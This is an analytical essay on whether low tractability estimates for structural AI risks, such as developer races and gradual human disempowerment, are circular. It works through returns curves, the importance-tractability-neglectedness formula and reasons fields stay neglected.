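# Judging the tractability of neglected AI risks when the judgment depends on who already works on them

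## What structural AI risk is and why its neglect is said to be circular

Structural AI risk is risk that comes from competition, incentives or the interaction of many actors and systems, and that nobody can trace to one system's fault or one person's misuse. Two AI companies create a structural risk if each cuts a month of safety testing because the other might launch first. An economy that gradually stops needing human workers also creates one if the workers' influence over it depended on being needed.

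Far more people work on making individual AI systems behave as intended than on structural risks. One reason people give is that structural problems look intractable, meaning that extra money and researchers would not solve much of them. Critics reply that this judgment is circular, because researchers cannot show progress without datasets, measures and test environments, and nobody builds those for a problem that looks hopeless. If the critics are right, a low estimate of tractability mostly reflects past funding decisions. Otherwise, funders should believe the estimate and spend elsewhere.

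### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the 2010s, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into two kinds. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are those where they intend harm, such as forging a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

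Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out a great deal because it covers only the last link in the causal chain. They gave the example of European railways before the First World War. According to one account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to widen the war. Yet nobody had misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended.

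They used a counterfactual to distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents. Suppose the malicious user loses access to the system, or the careless engineer becomes careful. If most of the danger goes away, the risk was one of misuse or accident. If the danger stays roughly the same, the cause lies in the situation that all the actors share. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

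AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if it helped a state find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting. Existing incentives can also change how people build and use AI.

Policy made with only accidents and misuse in mind tends to miss such effects. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, pointed to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data for political advertising. Regulators and the public concentrated on the illegal sharing of data, for which they could hold someone accountable, and largely left alone the wider practice of targeting voters with AI.

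### A race that erodes safety margins

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

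Companies that build the most capable AI models face a version of this. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while society at large gets most of the benefit. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", defined as an AI race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, tied with two other risks for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6%, assuming that nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe, and the damage threshold is much easier to reach.

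### The gradual loss of human influence

The other leading example comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people might lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state a little at a time, even if no developer is reckless and nothing dramatic happens. These systems serve human interests today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

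As AI replaces that labour and thought, the dependence weakens, and people have less leverage when they vote or strike. Each replacement can make sense to the firm or ministry that makes it. The losses may also compound, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn alter economic behaviour. Even if no AI system seizes power, this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human control over the economy, culture and politics, which the authors class as an existential catastrophe.

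This is a disputed argument about what could happen. Kulveit and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in this scenario and a similar one, and argues that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome, but they thought intervention was possible and asked for measures of human influence that researchers have not yet built.

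*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that "risks where structural causes are especially important" would be a category with vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a different dividing line in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. By that standard, someone who blames Uber's engineers would call the Uber crash an accident, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to show how much structure matters. An estimator does better to rate a specific problem, such as developers shortening safety tests under competition, than "structural risk" as a whole.

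### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who want to do the most good with limited money or time often compare problems on three criteria. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now. In the right units, the product of the three is the good that one more person or dollar would do.

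Coefficient Giving, a grant-making foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the framework. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, developed it further with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its technical account, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and defines solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, so a motivated person can raise or lower a score by defining the problem more narrowly or broadly.

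Estimators can measure neglectedness by looking up spending and counting staff. Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires a prediction. If a field already has working techniques, 80,000 Hours estimates tractability from the cost-effectiveness of those techniques. If the problem needs new techniques, the score is usually a judgment call, ideally based on a survey of experts. The organisation's rules of thumb include asking whether rigorous evidence supports any existing intervention, and whether anyone could cheaply test a promising but unproven one.

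A problem without research tools does badly on both questions, however hard or easy it really is. Research tools are the datasets, measures, benchmarks and simulators that let many people study a problem. A testbed is a controlled environment in which researchers can produce a risk, measure it and act on it. Without tools like these, researchers have no rigorous evidence and no test that takes few resources. The rules allow for theoretical arguments and for long shots with a very large benefit, so a careful user need not score such a problem at zero, though a hurried one might.

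The scores matter because people act on them. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* applies the framework to AI and estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) and control. For many other AI risks, it puts the number in the tens. With so few people, the usual assumption that each extra person achieves less than the one before may not hold. According to a footnote in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, returns can sometimes rise with effort while fewer than 100 people work on an issue.

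### The charge of circularity

The charge is a loop of four steps:

1. Structural risks lack research tools, so the people who study them have little visible progress to show.
2. Seeing little progress, researchers and funders give the problems a low tractability estimate.
3. Because the estimate is low, money and people go elsewhere.
4. Without money and people, nobody builds the tools.

A figure produced this way is an endogenous estimate, meaning its value depends on the same allocation of effort that people use it to decide. But the argument that this is circular also rests on factual claims, some of which are less certain than others.

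The claim about tools is two claims. One is that the tools are missing, which now needs qualifying. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) is a benchmark built on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It starts from the premise that well-intentioned, competent agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together, and it matches the basic types of game between two players with two options each to AI risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives risks from the interaction of several AI agents their own category, on the ground that tests of single agents cannot predict them. A critic who says there are no tools should therefore say there are few, or give a date before which there were none. Even so, benchmarks for interacting AI agents are little help in measuring the declining influence of voters.

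The other claim is that the problem is tool-limited, meaning that missing tools are the main thing holding progress back. An estimator can't settle this by counting benchmarks, and has to know what happened after tools arrived, for this problem or comparable ones.

The critics also assert that people rated structural risks as intractable, and that they did so because they saw no progress. Both claims need written evidence, such as surveys or funders' stated reasons for refusing grants. The expert survey fits the charge rather poorly. When Saeri and colleagues asked the panel to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by organisations and governments, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study. However, a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate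 this effect from a belief in tractability. The experts were also judging what governments and companies could do, not whether technical research would make progress.

The argument also claims that low estimates drove people and money away. This can happen. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which few institutes study directly, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve, even though it causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. But neglect has other causes. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues argued that systemic risks are disregarded because the harms are opaque and slow to appear while the benefits are obvious, and because responsibility is spread so widely that regulation is hard to write or enforce. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that social scientists, whose expertise the subject needs, had been slow to take an interest in AI. If these explanations account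 for most of the neglect, correcting the tractability estimate would not bring many people back.

Finally, the tools often come from people working on related problems, whereas the critics assume they can only come from people who set out to work on this one. 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress on ageing has probably come from biomedical research aimed at other things. Similarly, a company that tests how its commercial AI agents bargain with one another might build a simulator that structural-risk researchers could use.

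The charge of circularity depends on all of these claims. If any of them is false, structural risks may still be badly neglected, but the neglect does not sustain itself in the way the critics describe. If all of them are true, the low estimate of tractability is weak evidence, but this does not show that the problems are tractable.

### Wentworth's complaint is a different one

The charge of circularity is easily confused with a better-known attack on the same research community, John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He thinks most AI safety researchers do the same, working on easy problems instead of the bottlenecks on which human survival may depend. He takes this as given, leaving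 the case for it to other posts, and explains how he thinks it came about.

Wentworth's explanation is mostly about selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, makes no progress after a few months, and switches topics. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some modest but tangible results, and continues with funding. Bob's results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether they matter for human survival. If this happens across a field, most of its researchers end up on easy problems, whether or not those are the valuable ones, though Wentworth concedes that on this model they might be. He adds a psychological mechanism, in which a researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to start on it, flinches, and finds a reason to do something easier.

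Both complaints involve selection for visible results, which is probably why people confuse them. But Wentworth complains that researchers choose problems where progress is already easy, whereas the circularity charge is that other problems look intractable because nobody has done the groundwork that would make progress possible. His examples of neglected hard problems are also technical problems in aligning very capable systems, and have little to do with competition or institutions.

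The remedies differ even more. Wentworth wants to recruit new people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, who in his experience see ways to make progress where others see none. He would put them in a community mostly separate from the present field. He does not ask for datasets or testbeds, and on his account a new benchmark for structural risk could even do harm by giving people like Bob another easy way to produce results. Someone who believes the charge of circularity would pay for the benchmark and expect ordinary researchers to make progress with it. A funder who accepts one complaint therefore has no particular reason to pay for the other's remedy.

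### What an estimator has to do

A much simpler explanation for the low estimates is that the problems may be hard in themselves, because solving them requires rivals to act against their short-term interests. If so, the estimates are correct, and better tools would mostly help researchers measure a failure more precisely.

To choose between this explanation and the circular one for a particular problem, an estimator has to take these steps in order:

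1. Decide what the tractability figure measures: the share of which problem, for what increase in resources, over how long.
2. Find out why so few people work on the problem. Low estimates of tractability are only one candidate.
3. Collect expert ratings, along with the experts' reasons, and give little weight to a rating that rests only on the absence of past progress.
4. Estimate what new tools would change by looking at other sciences that acquired them, including those where little followed.
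5. Check what the existing tools for structural risk have achieved.
6. Calculate whether to pay for tools first, counting the set-up cost, which is what a funder must spend on concepts, tools, data and training before research yields any results.

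## Deciding what the tractability figure measures

Two people can agree on every fact about a structural risk and still give it tractability scores that differ a thousandfold, because one is scoring a field on which people have spent $1 million and the other is scoring the same field after $100 million. This difference is easy to miss because people tend to combine the usual formula with an assumption that makes the score the same at any level of spending. That assumption is reasonable for many established fields but doubtful for one that has hardly begun.

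### The formula

Let I be the good that solving the whole problem would do, and let p(r) be the share of the problem that total spending of r would solve. The graph of p(r) against r is the problem's returns curve. "Share solved" needs interpretation for a structural risk such as a race between AI developers, which can't literally be 40% solved. The simplest reading is the share of the expected harm that the spending removes.

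If people have already spent R, the value of one more dollar is the importance of the problem times the slope of the curve at that point, written p′(R):

value of an extra dollar = I × p′(R)

Multiplying and dividing by R gives the three factors:

I × p′(R) = I × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R)

The expression in brackets is tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness. Suppose solving a problem would save a million years of healthy life, people have spent $10 million on it, and spending another 1% ($100,000) would solve a further 0.1% of it. Tractability is 0.1% divided by 1%, or 0.1. The product of the three factors is 1,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.01 years of healthy life per dollar.

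The formula holds for any curve, because the R in the brackets cancels the R in 1/R. It only rewrites the slope as three factors, so it helps only if people find those factors easier to judge than the slope itself. Because the bracket contains R, tractability changes with spending unless the curve has a special shape. A tractability figure can therefore be an endogenous estimate even when nobody has made a mistake, because it depends on R, which funders' past decisions set.

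The formula breaks down at R = 0. Any spending on an untouched problem is an infinite percentage increase, so neglectedness is infinite. If the slope is finite, tractability is zero, and zero times infinity is undefined, even though the first dollar may do an ordinary amount of good. An estimator could also abuse the formula by treating help for one poor person whom no charity has reached as a separate problem with infinite neglectedness, although helping her costs the same as helping her neighbour.

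Even when R is above zero, people use it to mean different things. The returns curve plots returns against total spending to date, but most people who say "double the field" mean its annual budget. If a field has spent $2 million a year for five years, doubling its budget for one year adds $2 million to a total of $10 million, an increase of only 20%. Doubling the total would take another $10 million.

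### Problems of unknown difficulty

In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt asked what to expect from spending on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economically efficient fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers. He supposed that each such problem is solved completely once spending reaches some threshold, D, and that spending less achieves nothing.

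Someone who is very unsure about D should spread her belief fairly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a cost between $1 million and $10 million seems about as likely as one between $10 million and $100 million. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With x at $1 million and y at $1 billion, every doubling of the total adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is the doubling from $2 million to $4 million or the one from $200 million to $400 million. The chance that a single extra dollar brings success is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)), which shrinks in proportion to what people have already spent.

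Failure raises these odds, which may seem backwards. If people spend $100 million without success, they can rule out every value of D below that. Only a tenfold range is left, and the chance that the next doubling of spending succeeds rises to about 30%. This assumes the upper limit of $1 billion is right, and Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems turn out to be impossible. Still, anyone who rates a problem as less tractable because a small budget produced nothing should check whether they had thought a small budget could succeed.

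The model also fails when people know something about the costs. Cotton-Barratt describes a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that costs 1,000 units. Nobody can succeed for less than 1,000, so the first few doublings are worthless. Covid vaccines were like this. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could never have solved the problem, because solving it included distributing doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly could have. Early money might still have helped by attracting later money, but in that case the later money was coming anyway.

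### The law of logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt argues that the returns to a whole field of research problems tend to follow the same pattern, but for a different reason. He assumes that the difficulties of the problems spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average no more valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million each and ten that cost $10 million each. If researchers solve the easiest first, the first ten cost $1 million in total, the next ten cost $10 million and the last ten cost $100 million. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore yields about the same benefit, which he calls the law of logarithmic returns.

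Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so he also considered two extreme cases. If they knew every cost and benefit and chose perfectly, the middle of the curve would still be roughly logarithmic. Returns would fall somewhat more slowly if they knew nothing and worked on everything at once. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4 when total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units. Under the logarithmic law it would have halved. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. But he warns that the approximation can break down towards the beginning or end of a field.

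Later writers have questioned the shape in the middle too. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) assumes that opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, with very many weak ones and a few strong ones. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the logarithmic model granted that this may suit cases where donors can spend money in many slightly effective ways, but he still preferred his own assumption for research breakthroughs. The choice of assumption affects the tractability figure. If benefits grew with the square root of spending, for instance, a hundredfold rise in spending would raise the figure tenfold, though each dollar would still do less than the one before.

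Under exactly logarithmic returns, p(r) = k × ln(r) + c, where k and c are constants. The slope at R is k/R, and multiplying by R leaves k, so tractability is the same at every level of spending and the neglectedness factor accounts for all of the diminishing returns. If structural risks had logarithmic returns from the first dollar, the charge of circularity could apply only to estimates of their tractability, because past neglect could have led people to misjudge it but could not have lowered it. Critics who think that early spending on tools would raise tractability itself must therefore assume a different curve.

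### Why most problems would fall within a hundredfold range

People who compare problems often assume that tractability varies much less than importance or neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' scoring scale covers eight orders of magnitude for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. A common rule of thumb narrows the tractability range to two orders of magnitude.

If returns are logarithmic and doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it, then a doubling would solve 1% of a problem ten times less tractable. Solving 10% of that problem would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources. Very few solvable problems seem that hard. With 1,000 times the resources, humanity would probably have a better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. A problem ten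 times more tractable than the typical one would be solved after a single doubling, and few important problems are that close to a solution. For most problems, one doubling should therefore solve between 1% and 100% of the problem.

An estimator could use this rule to dismiss a very low score for structural risk. If a colleague says that doubling the field would solve 0.01% of the problem, the rule suggests that she is far too pessimistic. But the rule has exceptions. Some problems may be unsolvable in principle. For others, nobody has a plan of attack, which is why, according to the mathematician Richard Hamming, nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. And returns on some problems are not logarithmic, especially for the next doubling.

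Any of the three could apply to structural risk. The last two are easy to confuse because a field with no tools and a field with no ideas look similar from outside, and there may be nobody to fund in either. One analyst ruled out adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors because they could find no organisation working on it.

A student who has spent 100 hours on a hard maths problem and tried every method she knows might reasonably put her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1%. Her chance could be much higher if she may spend those hours learning new mathematics. Both cases double the total hours, so the effect of "one doubling" is unclear until someone specifies how the added hours may be used.

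The hundredfold rule is also easy to misuse by accident. Suppose an estimator widens a narrow problem, such as developers cutting short the safety tests of their models, to include all harm from competition over AI between companies and states. Suppose also that this makes the problem 1,000 times more important and adds little to the relevant spending. If she assumes that tractability fell by at most a factor of 100, the wider problem scores ten times better, even if the extra money would go to the same projects.

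### A curve with a slow start

A simple curve shows how far tractability can move when the early money achieves little. Let

p(r) = r² ÷ (K² + r²)

where K is the spending that solves half the problem, here $100 million. The curve is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again as the problem nears a full solution. Working out R × p′(R) for this curve gives a tidy result: tractability equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share already solved.

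| Total spent so far | Share solved | Tractability | Further share solved by doubling the total | Further share solved per extra $1 million, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.02 | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 30% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 0.02 | 0.7% | 0.002% |

The tractability figure rises 2,500-fold as funding grows from $1 million to $100 million, although the problem stays the same. At $1 million, doubling the funding solves about 0.03% of the problem, less than a thirtieth of the 1% practical minimum under the hundredfold rule.

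The problem is 100 times more neglected at $1 million than at $100 million, but this only partly offsets its tractability being 2,500 times lower. An extra dollar therefore still does 25 times less good at $1 million. A donor would be mistaken to prefer the field with less funding just because it has less funding.

The table can also mislead because tractability is 0.02 both at $10 million, when the work has barely begun, and at $1 billion, when it is almost done. 80,000 Hours avoids this by measuring the share of the remaining problem that a doubling solves, which is about 3% at $10 million and about 75% at $1 billion. Either convention works, but an estimator who uses the remaining problem for tractability has to use it for importance as well.

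Now suppose an expert looks at the field at $1 million and correctly reports a tractability of 0.0002. If a funder assumes logarithmic returns, she will conclude that raising the total to $100 million would solve about 0.09% of the problem. On this curve it would solve 50%, so her assumption makes her estimate too low by a factor of more than 500.

I chose these numbers for convenience, and nothing is known about K for any structural risk.

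A problem that is hard in itself could have a curve that is also at 0.0002 at $1 million but stays flat as funding grows, so that $100 million really would solve only 0.09% of it. Nobody can tell the two curves apart by studying the field at $1 million. The dispute over circularity is largely about which curve a given problem has.

### Reasons to expect a slow start

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) distinguishes how much people have already invested in a cause from how much good the next investment would do. The first is easier to measure, so people tend to use it to estimate the second. Oesterheld argues that this is difficult because the estimate depends on the returns curve, whose shape varies. He expects many interventions to have increasing returns at first, as people learn, specialise and gain economies of scale. He thinks the first $10,000 or so in most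 causes goes on setting priorities, organising, and projects that may be little more than symbolic.

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached a similar view after looking into some very obscure animal welfare problems, including the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. At first he saw the fact that seemingly nobody worked on them as a point in their favour, but then he noticed how hard it is to start work on such problems. Someone has to build knowledge from scratch. A new organisation has to hire beginners, because nobody has experience, and they have no mentors. Supporters have to be persuaded to care about something they have never heard of. A donor funding a suicide hotline avoids these difficulties because existing organisations already know how to run one.

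Some set-up work is easier than it looks because skills transfer from neighbouring fields. Šimčikas, when asked about this, replied that animal advocates could reuse their experience lobbying legislators, but that corporate campaigns would not carry over because baitfish companies have no public brand to protect. Skills may transfer just as unevenly to work on structural risk. Economists already know how to model competition between firms, but hardly anyone has experience measuring how much influence citizens would keep over a state that no longer needed their labour.

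Šimčikas himself called this a minor argument against new causes, one that can be outweighed by the value of finding out how promising they are. He added that a cause with no immediate way to have an impact may still be promising once somebody has paid the set-up costs. A commenter concluded that neglectedness should be defined for an investment of a stated size. A small donation to a new field may all go to set-up costs, while a large one more than covers them, and a donor who spreads money thinly over many new fields may not cover them in any.

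On the curve in the table, starting from $1 million, the next $1 million solves 0.03% of the problem. Compared with that $1 million, the next $10 million solves four times as much per dollar (1.2% in total), and the next $100 million solves 17 times as much per dollar (about 50% in total).

Feng goes further and claims that returns are S-shaped in most real situations, with a lag, then growth, then maturity. He attributes this to large upfront investments, learning from experience, and network effects, where each adopter makes adoption more valuable to others. He thinks returns diminish where the benefits are separate and add up, as with bed nets against malaria. His main example of S-shaped returns is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, mostly into solar, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He thinks solar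 is at the start of its growth phase and that more money for it could do more good than money for less crowded technologies such as geothermal.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, but that curve describes how many people use them, and the good done by an extra dollar could follow a different path. Solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, but treaties and safety standards may not become cheaper as more are made. Network effects are the part of the argument most relevant to structural risk. If three of five leading developers agree to longer safety tests, the other two gain by launching early, and the agreement may collapse. Persuading the fifth could be worth more than persuading the first three combined.

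Thresholds like this don't always produce a slow start in expected returns. A campaign to pass a law achieves nothing until it wins a majority, but a campaigner who has no idea how many more votes she needs should give each extra vote some chance of being decisive. *Concave and convex altruism* (2022) makes the general point that uncertainty about the cost of such a project can restore diminishing expected returns, which is the same smoothing that Cotton-Barratt relied on. The slow start remains only where people know that a small sum is not enough, as they did with vaccines.

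### The case for high early returns

A familiar argument on the other side is that the first people to enter a field can take the easiest problems, so they should achieve the most per dollar. Returns must diminish eventually, because nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. Research in established fields also seems to get harder. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

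Even that last figure depends on how progress is measured. Chips now hold so many transistors that each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many per year as in the early 1970s. Returns per researcher have therefore fallen if progress is measured in doublings, but risen enormously if it is measured in transistors added. Someone estimating the tractability of a structural risk faces the same choice. Halving a 1% chance of catastrophe solves the same share of the problem as halving a 10% chance, but prevents only a tenth as much expected harm.

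Both arguments about early returns can be right about the same field. There may be plenty of easy discoveries that nobody can make until somebody has built a way to observe the problem. In that case returns would be low at first, and the low-hanging fruit argument would apply only once that work was done. A new field may also contain a few insights that need no tools, only a few months of a clever person's time. Those would make the first money unusually productive, and the period of low returns would come after it.

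In ordinary markets, increasing returns tend not to last. A firm whose costs fall as it grows will expand and undercut its rivals until the advantage runs out. Charities and research fields have no comparable mechanism. Few donors would notice that a field was just short of becoming productive, and fewer would raise the money to get it there. A field stuck on the flat part of its curve could therefore stay there for a long time.

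### Whether neglect predicts impact

The formula gives a neglected problem a high score on one factor. Whether such problems offer more good per dollar depends on how other funders choose where to spend. If they chose at random and returns diminished, neglected problems would have more good opportunities left, and neglect would be an excellent guide.

Suppose instead that the other funders share your values, are as well informed as you are, and always give where the next dollar does the most good. They would move money between fields until the next dollar did equal good in every field they funded. You would then learn nothing from how neglected a funded field was. Fields with no funding would be worse choices than the rest, because the other funders had considered them and decided against them.

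Real funders fall somewhere in between. When they know something you don't, a lack of funding is some evidence that the problem is less important or less tractable than it looks to you. This holds even after you have scored importance and tractability as well as you can, because your scores leave out what only they know. But few organisations research neglected causes in depth, so a problem may have no money simply because nobody has examined it. Low spending is therefore a good sign if it's because others care less than you do about the people affected, and a bad sign if it's because able researchers tried and gave up.

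An estimator can also miscount by using a broad definition of the problem for importance and a narrow one for neglectedness. She might judge the importance of gradual disempowerment by the whole future of human influence over society, but judge its neglectedness by counting only people whose job descriptions mention "gradual disempowerment". That leaves out constitutional lawyers, competition regulators, trade unions and everyone else whose work helps people keep their influence. To be consistent, she can count all of that work or shrink the problem to the part that the specialists could affect. The second is often more honest. Technical research on structural risk might remove only a small part of the harm even with unlimited money, in which case its returns curve should level off there instead of at 100%.

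### Counting one fact several times

The three criteria overlap in everyday speech, so the whole case for working on a problem can rest on one fact counted three times. If nobody works on a problem, it is neglected. It also looks important because it remains serious, and it looks tractable because nobody has tried the best approaches yet.

For structural risk, the same observation can even raise one estimator's tractability figure and lower another's. When a risk has no benchmark, one estimator rates it more tractable because building the first would take little effort, while another rates it less tractable because there is no evidence that anything works without one. Both have already counted the missing benchmark as a sign of neglect, so they are counting it twice.

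The usual remedy is to score each factor while holding the others fixed. Tractability then measures how much progress people could make on a problem compared with another that is equally neglected. This is worth doing because it stops the double counting. Assessors still need to know the returns curve, though, because two equally neglected problems can require very different amounts of set-up.

### Estimating the slope directly

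Since the formula only splits the slope p′(R) into pieces, some people prefer to estimate directly what a particular sum would achieve, which often takes less work. The economist Lant Pritchett, for example, compared research on economic growth with a well-tested anti-poverty programme that returned about $1.70 in benefits for each dollar spent. He put the cost of employing every economist in the world for 50 years at about $300 billion, and the extra output from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If the economists' work had raised the chance of that change by just four percentage points, it would have returned more per dollar than the programme. He didn't need to estimate the total size of the problem of poverty or current spending on it.

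Direct estimates also don't require assuming diminishing returns, and they make people describe actual projects. But most people have no intuition about what an extra $1,000 would do for a field like AI safety. They may find it easier to imagine the field at twice its size, and a score for each factor is easier to check for absurdity than a single final number. Defenders of the direct method answer that both methods require some idea of what solving the problem would cost, so neither is easier.

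The direct method works better for a new field because a percentage increase on almost nothing is hard to picture. An estimator can write down what $5 million over three years would pay for, perhaps a simulator of competing developers and eight researchers to use it, and ask how far their results could change anyone's decisions. Her answer will probably still be a guess, but it will be specific enough for other people to dispute, unlike a tractability score of 3 out of 10. If the projects are too vague to list, the field may have no plan for making progress.

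### What to state with the figure

Anyone who gives a tractability figure should state the total spent so far, the size of the increase in spending, the period over which people spend it and see results, and the research tools they are assumed to have. They should also define what the problem includes and count only spending on that.

The increase can be a percentage or a fixed sum, such as the $10 million that a 2025 survey used in its definition. A fixed sum avoids the breakdown at zero, but the result still depends on how much the field has already spent. On the S-shaped curve above, another $10 million solves 1.2% of the problem if the field has spent $1 million, and 4.8% if it has spent $100 million.

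Many published numbers lack one or more of these details. For example, Saeri and colleagues' experts in effect predicted that pragmatic efforts would remove 58% of the risk of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, but nobody specified what those efforts would cost. The answer indicates whether they think anything can be done, but it can't be compared with a figure for a doubling of research spending.

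People most often leave out the assumption about tools, which matters most when an estimate is accused of circularity. An estimator can give two figures for the same increase, one assuming that researchers work with their current tools and the other assuming that a usable testbed already exists, excluding the cost of building it. If both figures are low, missing tools are not the main obstacle. If only the first is low, a lack of tools may be limiting progress, and deciding whether to pay for them requires a separate calculation that includes their cost and the chance that they fail.

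## Finding out why so few people work on a problem

A field may be nearly empty because able people tried for years and gave up, because nobody could get the data they needed to start, or because journal editors dislike papers on the subject. These reasons should affect an estimate of tractability very differently.

### Explanations and the evidence for each

| Why few people work on it | What an estimator would expect to find | Effect on the tractability estimate |
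|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts failed | Well-funded projects that ended, and written reasons from the people who ended them | Lowers it |
| Research tools are missing | People with testable ideas and no way to test them; more work soon after a tool arrives | Lowers it for now, but tools could raise it |
| Technical researchers left it to policy researchers | Plenty of work in law, economics or political science under other names | Little, but the problem is less neglected than it looks |
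| Employers and journals do not reward the work | Researchers who drop the subject when they change jobs; more work wherever a funder pays for it | Little |
| People expect later AI, or the normal course of events, to solve it | People who say so, and who would join if they changed their minds | None directly, though it lowers importance |

A problem can be neglected for several reasons at once. Often the most useful evidence is the reason someone gives for having stopped working on it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) includes an example from another part of AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was a leading proponent of agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation rigorously. It moved away from this work because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in the time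 available. Someone who found the same history for a structural risk would have good grounds for giving it a low tractability score, at least over a short period.

The same report examines what AI companies stand to gain from each kind of safety research. People can trace a single AI system's failure to its developer, but when harm comes from several companies' systems interacting, it may be unclear whom to blame. Each company then has less reason to worry about its reputation, and regulators find it harder to write rules. Delaney and colleagues concluded that research on such interactions might progress slowly without outside funding, though they also thought companies would value agents that cooperate well. Anthropic has since compared groups of agents with single agents at finding software vulnerabilities, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety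 Incidents*. Companies may therefore take up the parts of structural risk that affect their products, but they have no obvious commercial reason to study the declining influence of voters.

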